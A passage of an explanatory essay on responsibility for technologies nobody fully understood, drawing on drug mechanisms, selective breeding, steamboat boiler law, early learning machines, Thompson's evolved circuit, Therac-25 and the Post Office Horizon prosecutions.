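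Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. The British pharmacologist John Vane explained its main mechanism in 1971, when he showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, which promote pain and inflammation. This also helped explain why aspirin upsets the stomach, since prostaglandins protect its lining. Doctors in the United States found the most serious danger to children around 1980 by comparing the medical histories of sick and healthy children, not by studying the mechanism. Children who took aspirin for flu or chickenpox were more likely to develop Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness.

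The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require a company to know a drug's mechanism if the drug is safe and shows some efficacy, as *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* explains. But unexplained medicines are rarer than people often suppose. *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues, 2012) starts from two widely cited estimates, that 7% of approved drugs had no known target (the molecule in the body through which a drug acts) and that up to 18% had no well-defined mechanism.

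The researchers took 1,382 approved drugs from a public database and narrowed them down to 78 that seemed to lack a target. They used a computer program to compare the chemical structure of each with substances known to act on more than 2,500 targets, then searched the literature. In most cases somebody had already published a plausible target that was missing from the database. Only 13 drugs, or about 1% of the original 1,382, still had none. In a separate list of 1,431 drugs from around the world, the number without a target fell from 352 to 44.

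Knowing a drug's target is still far from knowing how the drug works, as Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues point out. A drug may act on several targets, and binding to a protein in a test tube does not prove that this is what helps the patient. Accepted explanations can also be false. Benzquinamide, a drug for nausea, was generally thought to act on histamine and muscarinic receptors, but it had hardly any effect on either when the researchers tested it. They found no convincing target for metformin, one of the most widely prescribed drugs in the world.

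Experts can also disagree about what counts as an explanation. *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets* (Santos, Ursu and colleagues, 2016) describes dronedarone, a heart drug approved in 2009, whose US label gives its mechanism as "unknown". One database linked it to 18 proteins, another linked it to a single potassium channel, and a third named no primary target.

Companies still seem to be bringing unexplained drugs to market. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) classed the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the 583 new drugs (8.4%) that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023, and for 12 of the 424 (2.8%) that the European Medicines Agency approved. Most of the difference comes from drugs that only the FDA approved. These figures are compatible with the earlier 1%, because a drug can have a plausible target while its mechanism remains unclear, and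 new drugs have had less time to attract research.

Medicines therefore show that people have not always understood what they sell. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because what nobody understands about aspirin or lithium is largely the human body, which no company designed.

### Selective breeding

Breeders selected animals for particular features before anyone understood the mechanism inside the animals that passed those features on. In the eighteenth century Robert Bakewell, a farmer in Leicestershire, produced sheep that fattened unusually fast. He mated close relatives that had the features he wanted, and he hired out his rams to other farmers, which let him compare their lambs. Sir John Sebright, who bred pigeons, boasted that he could produce any feather in three years and a particular head and beak in six. Charles Darwin repeated the boast in *On the Origin of Species* (1859),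 where he also wrote that the laws of inheritance were "quite unknown". Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, but biologists ignored them until 1900, and nobody knew the structure of DNA until 1953.

Twentieth-century breeders predicted their results with a short formula, *R* = *h*² · *S*. *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the flock's average, *R* is how far their offspring exceed it, and *h*² is the share of the parents' advantage that carries over. Suppose the average sheep weighs 60 kg, a farmer breeds from animals that average 68 kg, and their lambs grow up to average 62 kg. Then *h*² is 2/8, or 0.25. If the farmer next chooses parents 4 kg above the average, the lambs should come out about 1 kg above it. The calculation requires no knowledge of genes. It predicts the lambs' average weight but not the weight of any one lamb, much as the curves AI developers use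 forecast a model's average error but not how it will do in a particular case.

Breeders who chose animals by results could also spread a fault without knowing it. Impressive, an American Quarter Horse born in 1969, was so muscular that breeders bred him to a huge number of mares, and show judges rewarded his heavily muscled descendants. Some of these horses had attacks of trembling and weakness, and a few died. In 1992 scientists traced the attacks to a mutation in a gene that controls the flow of sodium into muscle cells.

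Of these technologies, breeding is the most like training a model, because in both, people judge the results without designing the parts. Breeding is also thousands of years older than the steam engine, so people were making things whose workings they did not understand long before they built complicated machines.

### Intellectual debt

In *Intellectual Debt* (2019), the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain compared machine learning at its best to a Magic 8-Ball fortune-telling toy that happens to be consistently right. People who accept such answers without looking for the theory behind them take on what he calls intellectual debt, because they get the benefit at once and put off the work of explaining the answers.

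He borrowed the idea from programmers, who say they take on technical debt when they patch a system hastily and put off cleaning it up. In 2012, for example, a routine software update at the Royal Bank of Scotland went wrong, and millions of customers could not withdraw money or make payments.

Aspirin is Zittrain's standard example of "intellectual debt", his term for what people take on when they use something that works without knowing why. In aspirin's case, the explanation took about a century. In the longer version of his essay (2022), Zittrain dates it to 1995, when researchers published a detailed picture of how aspirin disables the enzyme that makes prostaglandins. The usual date is 1971, the year of Vane's discovery. Both are defensible, because scientists tend to work out such explanations in stages. Zittrain does not think people should refuse to use what they cannot explain,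 and writes that only "the consummate pedant" would turn down a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked.

Zittrain worries that the debt compounds, and he gives three reasons. The first is that someone who does not know why a system works cannot easily tell when it will stop working. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat in a way that people could not see, and Google's image classifier identified it as guacamole with complete confidence. He argues that when people have a theory, its first failures warn them that something is wrong. The deaths under chloroform support him, since doctors had a long record of successful operations and still could not say which patients were in danger.

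Zittrain also expects unexplained systems to interact. He writes that the number of tests needed to find harmful drug combinations grows exponentially with the number of drugs, which is true if we count combinations of every size. Twenty drugs form 190 pairs, which a laboratory might test, but more than a million combinations in total. Drug companies and doctors mostly discover bad interactions after a drug is on sale. Zittrain thinks machine learning will spread the same problem to many other fields as models start to take in data produced by other models.

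His example of such an interaction is a used biology book that two sellers offered on Amazon in 2011. Each day the first seller set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and the second set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Together these rules raised both prices by about 27% a day, and the cheaper copy reached $1.7 million. At that rate a $30 book would reach that price in about seven weeks. The example shows the danger of interaction well, but it is a weak example of intellectual debt because anyone could have explained either rule in a sentence. Understanding each rule would not have been enough to prevent the runaway prices unless someone had also looked at the two together.

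Zittrain's last reason is that companies hold much of the data and may be satisfied with answers that work, while the academics who would most like to find the theory often cannot see the models. If public funders also reward answers over explanations, fewer people will try to find out why the answers work. Medicine is somewhat reassuring, since university scientists had already published likely targets for most of the drugs on Gregori-Puigjané's list. But those scientists had decades to study drugs whose formulas did not change. Lindsey's team at Anthropic published its study of Claude 3.5 Haiku about five months after the model came out, and by then the company was already selling a newer one.

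## How was responsibility assigned when steam boilers burst for unknown reasons?

In June 1816 the crew of the *Washington*, a steamboat on a trial run near Marietta, Ohio, gathered at the stern to haul in an anchor. The end of a cylinder blew off, and a column of scalding water killed several of them. It was the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Over the next three decades 185 boats blew up on the western rivers and 45 in the rest of the country.

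*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) quotes the historian Louis Hunter's estimate that boiler explosions killed some 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) reports that Denault later counted 2,221 deaths over roughly the same period. An explosion usually destroyed the boiler and often killed the people standing next to it, so little evidence usually remained of what had gone wrong. Congress and the courts had to decide who should be held responsible for the deaths while engineers were still arguing about why boilers burst.

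### What engineers believed

A western steamboat needed a lot of power to climb a fast river, and a light engine because the water was shallow, so builders used high-pressure steam from a row of long iron boilers. Each boiler had one or two flues, pipes that carried hot gas from the fire through the water. The water had to cover the flues, and the usual margin was about an inch. The pump that topped up the water ran off the engine, so it stopped when the boat stopped, but the fire went on burning. Most explosions happened at or near a dock.

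Engineers knew from experience that low water was dangerous, but they disagreed about why. Some thought that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. Witnesses' reports of a blue flame seemed to support this. Others thought that fresh water entering a boiler full of very hot steam instantly turned into steam at enormous pressure, and a few blamed electricity. Many western engineers were sure that a boiler with plenty of water could not burst.

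### The Franklin Institute experiments

In February 1830 a boiler on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* burst at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people. Congress asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. He paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, and historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. The physicist Alexander Dallas Bache led the work from 1831 to 1836 and put its cost at about $1,500.

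Bache's team built two small boilers. One was a glass cylinder 14 inches long and 8 inches across, with brass ends, so they could watch the water boil. The other was an iron boiler three feet long in a brick furnace. Separate thermometers measured the temperatures of the water and the steam, and the team could compare the water level shown on a gauge with the true level.

The hydrogen theory failed because water did not decompose in the boiler. The theory about hot steam also failed, because injecting water into very hot steam lowered the pressure, and adding more water lowered it further. The team also blew up boilers in an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia. A boiler burst just as violently when they raised its pressure slowly, which contradicted Western boatmen's belief that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion.

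They also tested safety devices. French law required boilers to have plugs made of an alloy that would melt if the boiler overheated. The team found that steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy, making it less reliable, and Bache proposed enclosing it in a tube. Meanwhile, the chemist Walter Johnson led a separate group that measured how heat affected the strength of iron and copper.

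The experiments showed that water is harmless when it meets hot steam, but this did not prove that it is harmless when it meets red-hot iron. In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce still blamed many explosions on water meeting red-hot iron. When passengers rushed to one side of a boat at a landing, the boat tilted and water ran out of the higher boilers into the lower ones. The bare flues became red-hot, and when the boat righted itself the water flowed back over them.

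The findings also spread slowly. According to Langlois and colleagues, the institute published its report in its own journal and in a separate printing of only 500 copies. Few people on the rivers read it until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report, and the government printed 10,000 copies. Even then some engineers were not interested. In December 1850 at New Orleans, according to a captain whose boat was moored nearby, a boy offered the *Knoxville*'s engineer a pamphlet on explosions, and the engineer replied that he understood his business. The *Knoxville* exploded later that day. The pamphlet might not have saved him, since its author was promoting his own safety device, which Bernhardt says apparently did not work well.

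### The Act of 1838

In April 1838 the *Moselle*, one of the fastest boats on the Ohio, exploded near Cincinnati. *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) puts the number of dead at 81, while Langlois and colleagues put it at 151. That July the U.S. Congress passed an act "to provide for the better security of the lives" of steamboat passengers, the first federal safety regulation.

Normally, an injured passenger who sued for negligence had to prove that somebody had been careless, which was very hard when the boiler was in pieces and nobody agreed about why boilers burst. Section 13 made the explosion itself "full prima facie evidence" of negligence, which was enough to win the case unless the defendant rebutted it. Lawyers call this kind of rule a presumption of fault. The owner was liable "until he shall show that no negligence has been committed" by him or his employees, so he lost if the cause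 remained unknown and he could not prove that everyone had taken proper care.

Other sections required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months and to employ experienced engineers. Whenever a boat stopped, the master had to open the safety valve to keep the pressure down, or pay a fine of $200. Anyone working on board whose negligence caused a death was guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years of hard labour.

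The safety-valve rule shows the risk of writing precautions into law before people understand the danger. The Senate committee warned in 1840 that opening the valve without also pumping in water "tends to produce the very effect it was designed to prevent", because the escaping steam used up water and exposed the flues sooner. But the rule stayed in force. In *United States v. Farnham* (1853), a federal judge in New York told a jury that a captain could be guilty of manslaughter if his failure to have the valve opened at a dock had caused the explosion. Other ways of lowering the pressure, such as opening the furnace doors, were no substitute. The engineer's greater knowledge of steam did not excuse the captain, because the captain was in command.

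### The *New World*

The Supreme Court applied section 13 in *Steamboat New World et al. v. King* (1853). Frederick King, a former waiter on the *New World*, was travelling free from Sacramento to San Francisco in June 1851 when a boiler flue exploded and scalded him so badly that he was disabled for life. A lower court awarded him $2,500, and the owners appealed.

The owners had a respectable defence. A state inspector had passed the boilers for a pressure of 40 pounds per square inch and a federal inspector for 35, and two crew members swore that the pressure had been only 23. The owners' lawyer argued that they were not responsible for a hidden defect if nobody had been negligent. But a rival boat had been a quarter of a mile behind, and the first boat to reach the next stop, Benicia, could expect to pick up 25 to 50 passengers. One passenger had seen the engineer run to a window ten or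 fifteen times in a very short period to look back at the other boat.

The court concluded that the boats had been racing. It did not believe the 23-pound figure, and it would not take the word of the people whose conduct was in question that they had been careful. King kept his $2,500. The court never established why the flue burst, and section 13 did not require it to. It also held that an engineer who fails to use the necessary skill is grossly negligent, whether he was inattentive or never had the skill.

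### An engineer on trial

Criminal courts treated uncertainty differently. In March 1849 the steamboat *Virginia* blew up at a landing on the Ohio River, and in *United States v. Taylor* (1851) the government prosecuted its engineer, John Taylor, for manslaughter. He had let off no steam at the last two stops, and a three-pound wrench hanging from the safety valve's lever held the valve down a little harder than usual. About an hour before the explosion, the pilot had found him reading a pamphlet. But witnesses described him as skilled, sober and unusually careful.

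The prosecutor complained that explosions on the western rivers were appalling, "yet nobody is to blame; this is wrong." Taylor's lawyers answered with a series of possible causes. One of them, R. P. L. Baber, used a formula for the pressure at which a boiler should burst:

*P* = 2 · *S* · *t* / *D*

Here *S* is the strength of the iron, *t* its thickness and *D* the diameter of the boiler. The *Virginia*'s boilers were 36 inches in diameter and made of quarter-inch iron. If the iron could bear 60,000 pounds per square inch, they should have held up to about 833 pounds (Baber calculated 888). Engineers took a quarter of the bursting pressure as the safe limit, which gives about 208 pounds. Even with iron of average strength, 45,000 pounds, the limit would have been 156, and the evidence was that the pressure had never gone above 131. If the iron was sound, the boiler should not have burst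 from ordinary pressure. The defence suggested that the boat had tilted at the landing and uncovered a flue.

The judge, John McLean, thought there was no evidence that the boat had tilted. In one of the two surviving versions of his instructions to the jury, he said water touching a red-hot boiler "is immediately converted into gas". He may only have meant steam, but his words closely resemble the theory Bache's team had disproved 15 years earlier.

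McLean held that if a man took the job of engineer without being qualified, "his ignorance is no excuse, but rather an aggravation of his offense." The engineer's fault lies in taking charge of a dangerous machine before he has learned how to run it. Philosophers reason the same way about John, who threw away the treadmill's instruction booklet unread. But McLean also said that an engineer was guiltless if he had done everything that "a skillful engineer could have done" in his place. The law therefore required an engineer to know only what skillful engineers knew. Nobody claimed that Taylor was unskilled, so the remark about ignorance did not decide his case.

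McLean also told the jury that section 13 did not apply, because an explosion was not in itself evidence of guilt in a criminal trial. The prosecution had to prove specific negligence, and the jury acquitted Taylor. An unexplained explosion therefore hurt an owner sued by a passenger but helped an engineer prosecuted by the government. The difference is easy to defend, since a convicted engineer could be imprisoned for ten years, while an owner who lost a lawsuit only had to pay money.

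A US House bill of February 1848, *H. R. 254*, which never became law, would have fined owners between $500 and $5,000 whenever an explosion killed someone, and would have exposed the captain and engineer to a fine, six months in prison or both. They could have avoided the penalty only by proving that the explosion had a specific cause they "could not control or avert". An engineer who had done everything right but did not know why his boiler burst would have had no defence.

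### Did the law make boilers safer?

Section 13 could work only if injured passengers sued, and few did. Langlois and colleagues attribute this partly to attitudes towards lawsuits at the time and partly to the poverty of many owners, who could not have paid. Owners with money could insure their boats, but the Senate committee pointed out that this reduced the owner's risk without reducing the public's.

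Inspection was weak as well. The 1838 Act did not say what inspectors should look for, and the owner paid them five dollars a visit. Some issued certificates without going on board. Inspectors did not have to test boilers under pressure, although the Senate committee considered this the only practical way to measure a boiler's strength.

In 1852 Congress replaced this system for passenger boats with a federal inspection service. Inspectors licensed engineers and pilots, and once a year they pumped each boiler full of water to one and a half times its working pressure. A weak boiler would leak or split during the test, but without much violence, because water barely compresses. Inspectors could therefore reject a weak boiler without knowing why boilers exploded. The Act also required a second safety valve, locked in a case so the crew could not tamper with it. At the owners' request, Congress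 dropped the presumption of fault. The Supreme Court could still apply it to the *New World* because that explosion had happened the year before.

To judge the effect of the two Acts, Langlois and colleagues estimated the total distance passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers each year, then divided the numbers of explosions and deaths by that distance.

| Year | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
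|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 0.080 | 0.596 |
| 1830 | 0.101 | 1.151 |
| 1838 | 0.024 | 0.475 |
| 1852 | 0.008 | 0.117 |
| 1860 | 0.002 | 0.040 |

Travel became far safer per mile, but this would have been hard to see at the time because total explosions and deaths rose. Calculated from the rates, there were 4 explosions and 30 deaths in 1825, and 6 explosions and 111 deaths in 1860, when people travelled 55 times as many miles in total. The 1830 peak in the rates is probably too high, because the mileage given for that year looks like a mistake. It is identical to the 1828 figure and well below those for 1829 and 1831, although the boats' total tonnage had grown.

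The researchers then tested whether each Act changed the rates beyond the general downward trend, allowing for the age of the boats and how crowded they were. After the 1852 Act, explosions per mile were about 65% lower than expected from the trend. The effect disappeared when they moved the law's date to 1848 or 1850 in the model, which supports dating the drop to 1852. The 1838 Act had no significant effect in any version of the model.

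That second result is less certain than it sounds. The average explosion rate fell by more than half around the time of the first Act, from about 0.023 in 1833 to 1838 to about 0.010 in 1839 to 1844. The model treats this fall as part of the long-term trend, which may be right. But the researchers do not publish the results for 1838, so readers cannot see how close they came to finding an effect.

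Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research, and the government's work in spreading it, may have done more for safety than regulation did. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The widely read report of 1849 came only three years before the second Act, and in the same period many boats acquired glass water gauges and a separate pump, known as a "doctor", that kept the boilers full while the boat was stopped. So much changed at once that 36 years of figures are not enough to separate the effects. Denault's 1993 dissertation, which supplied the data, reached a different conclusion about the second Act. According to Bernhardt, Denault found no proof that the inspection service had reduced the rate of deaths and injuries. The joint paper is marked as a first draft, and the economics catalogue IDEAS lists it only as a working paper, not as a journal article.

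Langlois and colleagues were arguing against the historian John G. Burke, whose 1966 article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" remains the best-known account. Burke thought that leaving safety to the self-interest of owners had failed, and that public outrage and scientific experts together pushed a reluctant Congress into increasingly effective regulation. The figures count against part of this account, since travel was becoming safer before Congress acted. But they do not show that the owners' self-interest was enough, and Langlois and colleagues themselves credit the 1852 Act, especially its pressure tests, with a large drop in explosions.

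Neither account gives much credit to the presumption of fault. The presumption settled who should pay when nobody could explain an explosion, more than ten years before most people on the rivers had access to a sound explanation. But explosions per mile were lowest from 1853 to 1860, after Congress had dropped the presumption.

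## Had computers already outrun their programmers' understanding before modern AI?

A person writes every line of an ordinary program, so it seems the programmer must know what the machine will do. The English mathematician Ada Lovelace gave the classic statement of this view in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" but could not originate anything.

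Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, quoted Lovelace's remark a century later in a paper on whether machines can think. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," Turing (1950) replied, often because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He argued that people who think a machine cannot surprise its programmer assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He had written a small program for the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. Turing knew the rule, so the program was a mystery only to other people.

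Turing expected learning machines to be a mystery to their makers as well. Instead of writing a program that thinks like an adult, he suggested writing a simple one that resembles a child's mind and then teaching it. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely. He had taught one such machine "a few things", but by methods too odd for him to count it as a success. He wrote that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but could still predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. Even in ordinary computing, where people aimed to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment, they managed it only "with a struggle".

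Turing also explained how learning can change a machine's rules even though rules completely determine what the machine does. He said that the rules for learning stay fixed, and the machine changes only lesser, temporary rules. Lovelace's remark is still true of the fixed rules, which a programmer has to know how to write, but not of the temporary ones. A teacher can order a machine to learn something without knowing how to order it to do what it has learned.

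### Wiener and Samuel

By the end of the 1950s there was a well-known learning machine to argue about. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that played checkers (draughts) and improved with practice. It judged a position by adding up features, each multiplied by a weight:

score = *w*₁ · *f*₁ + *w*₂ · *f*₂ + …

Suppose *f*₁ is the program's lead in pieces, with a weight of 10, and *f*₂ is how many more moves it has available than its opponent, with a weight of 1. A move that wins a piece but leaves the program with two fewer available moves than its opponent scores 10 − 2 = 8. A move that wins nothing but leaves it with six more scores 6, so the program takes the piece. If practice raises the second weight to 3, the two moves score 4 and 18, and the program passes up the piece for mobility. Samuel chose the features and wrote the rule for adjusting the weights, but he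 did not decide that the program should pass up the piece.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in the journal *Science*, Wiener (1960) wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play, IBM's checkers machines could beat their programmer. He took this to mean that the machines were no longer completely under their maker's control. He argued that this kind of programming deprives both designer and operator of "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

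Wiener conceded that people may be able to comprehend the behaviour of any machine they build "sooner or later". But this might take years, and the machine might finish its task long before then, so understanding could come too late to prevent harm.

For the same reason, Wiener did not think an off switch was enough. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. An operator may likewise be able to stop a machine but not know that it is time to do so. Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The example works better as a warning about goals, Wiener's other concern, than as a case of a machine that nobody understands, since anyone could count the bottles. If people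 cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, they "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

On this view, the people in charge have most of their responsibility before they switch the machine on. They choose its purpose and decide whether to run it, and they cannot use the speed of events as an excuse if they knew beforehand that events would move too fast. The philosopher Andreas Matthias later concluded instead that the loss of control over learning machines can leave nobody to blame.

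Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* that September, writing that a machine "is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what someone has put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) was still writing of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

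The great attraction of Samuel's view is that it leaves a programmer very little room to blame the machine. Its weakness is that the programmer may not know what the machine will "derive" from his rules. In the example above, the preference for mobility follows from Samuel's rules, but he could have learned of it only by running the program or looking at the weights. Samuel's argument overlooks this, a mistake Turing had pointed out ten years earlier. Samuel was right about where the program's strategy came from, but blame also depends on what a person knew or should have known, which his argument does not settle.

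Samuel's own program was also easy to understand. It used a few dozen features, each with a name and a meaning in the game, so he could print out the weights and see how much each feature counted. Wiener probably exaggerated how much understanding Samuel had lost, though his argument is stronger for programs with many more weights that don't correspond to named features.

### Weizenbaum on programs that nobody understands

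Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that a program can become incomprehensible even if it does not learn. One chapter of the book is about large systems that many programmers have written and patched over the years.

Suppose the author of a payroll program leaves, the tax law changes, and a second programmer adds an exception. A third finds that some employees get the wrong pay and adds a correction that happens to rely on the exception. Ten years later, nobody can state all the rules the program uses to calculate anyone's wages, and nobody dares to remove the exception because something else might stop working. Weizenbaum thought that such systems could therefore only grow, and that organisations came to depend on them anyway.

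Weizenbaum worried most about what this did to responsibility. If nobody knows the rules a system uses to make decisions, nobody can say whether those rules are right, and he concluded that in an important sense these systems had no authors. This goes a little too far, because a person wrote every line of the payroll program, and a patient programmer with access to the code can usually trace one wrong payslip to the lines that caused it. But nobody understands the whole program any more or can say what a change to it will do. This ignorance is largely a matter of time and money, since an employer could pay people to document the program or write a new one.

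### Thompson's circuit

A machine can also come about without anyone designing its parts. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, which Adrian Thompson presented in 1996, describes how a desktop computer at the University of Sussex found an electronic circuit by trial and error while he worked on another project.

He used a chip that software can rewire. It has 4,096 cells, and he used 100 of them in one corner. Each cell takes signals from its neighbours, combines them by a simple logical rule and passes on the result. A string of 1,800 ones and zeros sets the rules and connections for all 100 cells, so there are 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible settings, a number with 542 digits.

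The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz electrical tone, which repeats 1,000 times a second, from a 10 kHz one. Its output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally include a clock to time the waves, but Thompson did not allow one. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while even the faster wave takes a ten-thousandth of a second to repeat, so the cells had to time waves far slower than their own reactions. Many people thought this could not be done.

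The computer started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played the circuit ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, five of each kind, and measured the output. Leaving out some small corrections, the score was

score = |*V*₁ − *V*₁₀|

where *V*₁ is the average output voltage during the 1 kHz bursts and *V*₁₀ the average during the 10 kHz bursts. The string with the highest score went into the next generation unchanged. To make the other 49, the computer picked parents from the current 50, favouring those with higher scores. Seven times out of ten it spliced two parents together, and it flipped an average of 2.7 digits in each new string. Then it tested the new generation in the same way.

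None of the first 50 circuits showed any ability to do the task, and the best of them put out a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations, the best circuit was more or less copying its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from a few rare spikes that were gone by about generation 4,100. Thompson took his final circuit from generation 5,000, after 250,000 five-second tests, or about two weeks of testing.

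To find out which cells the circuit was using, he first traced the wiring. Only about half of the cells were connected in a way that could affect the circuit's output. He then had a program pick a cell at random and fix its output at 0 or 1. The program released the cell if the circuit did worse, left it fixed if not, and then tried another. He found that only 32 cells mattered.

Some of the 32 cells had no path to the output. One of them sent its result nowhere, yet the circuit worked much worse when Thompson held it at a constant value. He guessed that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects. A human designer prevents such influences because they make a circuit impossible to analyse piece by piece, but the selection procedure rewarded anything that raised the score.

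This also tied the circuit to the conditions in which it had developed. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C to which it had been exposed during the run. When Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb, or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, the output began to flicker. When he loaded the best string into a different corner of the same chip, its score dropped by about 7%, although the corners were supposed to be identical. Another string from the final generation worked almost perfectly there, and a further 100 generations restored perfect performance.

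By 1999 researchers had explained much of the circuit but not the most important part. The circuit was inactive during each pulse of the tone, yet within 200 billionths of a second of the pulse's end it had somehow registered the pulse's length. Most of the cells turned a tiny initial difference into a steady output, and the unconnected cells seemed to adjust delays in signals passing beside them. But nobody could say for certain where the initial difference came from. A computer simulation of the circuit failed to do the task, and so did a copy made from separate chips.

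Even so, the researchers could address the safety concern that such a circuit might work for months and then suddenly malfunction. They showed that this was very unlikely, because the input returned the whole circuit to the same known state thousands of times a second.

Other evolved circuits were also hard to explain. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described attempts to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, and found that one of their circuits was instead picking up radio waves from nearby computers. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), later analysis often failed to explain even the designs that stayed within the rules.

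Thompson's experiment is a closer precedent for modern AI than any steam engine. An automatic procedure adjusted a string of numbers to raise a score, much as training adjusts a model's weights. Thompson knew the principle and the procedure but not the resulting mechanism. Amodei's "essentially unprecedented" is therefore too strong if it means that no engineer had been in this position before. But Thompson's experiment used only 100 cells for one small task, and he did not sell the result.

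### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Ordinary software was hurting people before modern AI, and it was often hard to find anyone who would answer for the harm. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum attributed this difficulty to four barriers to accountability, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applied to machine learning.

She called the first "many hands". Designers, programmers, managers and testers all contribute to a system, and each can truthfully say that their own part did not cause the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that investigations of plane crashes and similar disasters involving computers usually point to many causes. The second barrier is bugs. Every programmer knows that large programs contain errors, so it is easy to treat any one of them as bad luck, even when better testing would have caught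 it. The third is that people blame the computer itself, as when a clerk tells a customer that "the system" will not allow a refund. The fourth is that software companies claim the rights of owners but use their licence terms to refuse liability for what the software does.

Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a Canadian radiation machine for treating cancer. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. Its makers had replaced some of the mechanical safety devices of earlier models with software, and at first they insisted that an overdose was impossible. Fritz Hager, a physicist at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, worked with the machine's operator to reproduce one of the faults, which appeared only when the operator corrected a mistyped setting very quickly. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* goes through the four barriers in this case and adds that the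 FDA changed its reporting requirements for radiation equipment afterwards.

The Therac-25's software was not trained on data, and its fault could be explained once Hager was able to reproduce it. None of Nissenbaum's barriers depends on a machine being too complicated to understand. They make it hard to hold anyone accountable even when an explanation exists, and they give people less reason to look for an explanation.

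### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999, Britain's Post Office branches began using Horizon, an accounting system built by the computer company ICL, later part of Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who run branches as independent contractors, had to make up shortfalls in their accounts, and some of the shortfalls existed only in the software. One fault froze the screen while a subpostmaster was recording a delivery of cash, and each further press of the Enter key recorded the delivery again. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, Horizon recorded an £8,000 delivery as £32,000, so the branch appeared to have lost £24,000.

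Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, according to the Law Gazette. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* gives a figure of over 700, but that covers only the Post Office's own prosecutions, and other authorities also brought cases. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports only 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, most of them after an early version of Horizon came into use in 1996. The rate therefore rose from about eight a year to more than fifty, which meant that either subpostmasters had suddenly become far more dishonest or something was wrong with the evidence.

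The law made it hard to argue that the computer was wrong. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer's record had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing this section in 1997. The Post Office had asked for the repeal because a prosecution could fail on what the Law Gazette calls "technical requirements". In 2000 the courts began to presume that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence that it had not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the rule as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

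In theory, a defendant only had to show that the software might have been faulty, and the prosecution then had to prove it had worked. But a subpostmaster could see little more than the figures on the screen. Fujitsu's engineers kept records of known errors, and the Post Office decided what to disclose in its own prosecutions. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. Her lawyers had tried several times before the trial to get fuller Horizon records, with little success.

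The English rule favoured the machine's owner and put the burden on the person who knew least about the machine. The American steamboat law of 1838 had instead presumed against the owner, who ran the machine and employed its engineers. A presumption can be a sensible way to deal with missing evidence, but it should not favour a side that is withholding that evidence.

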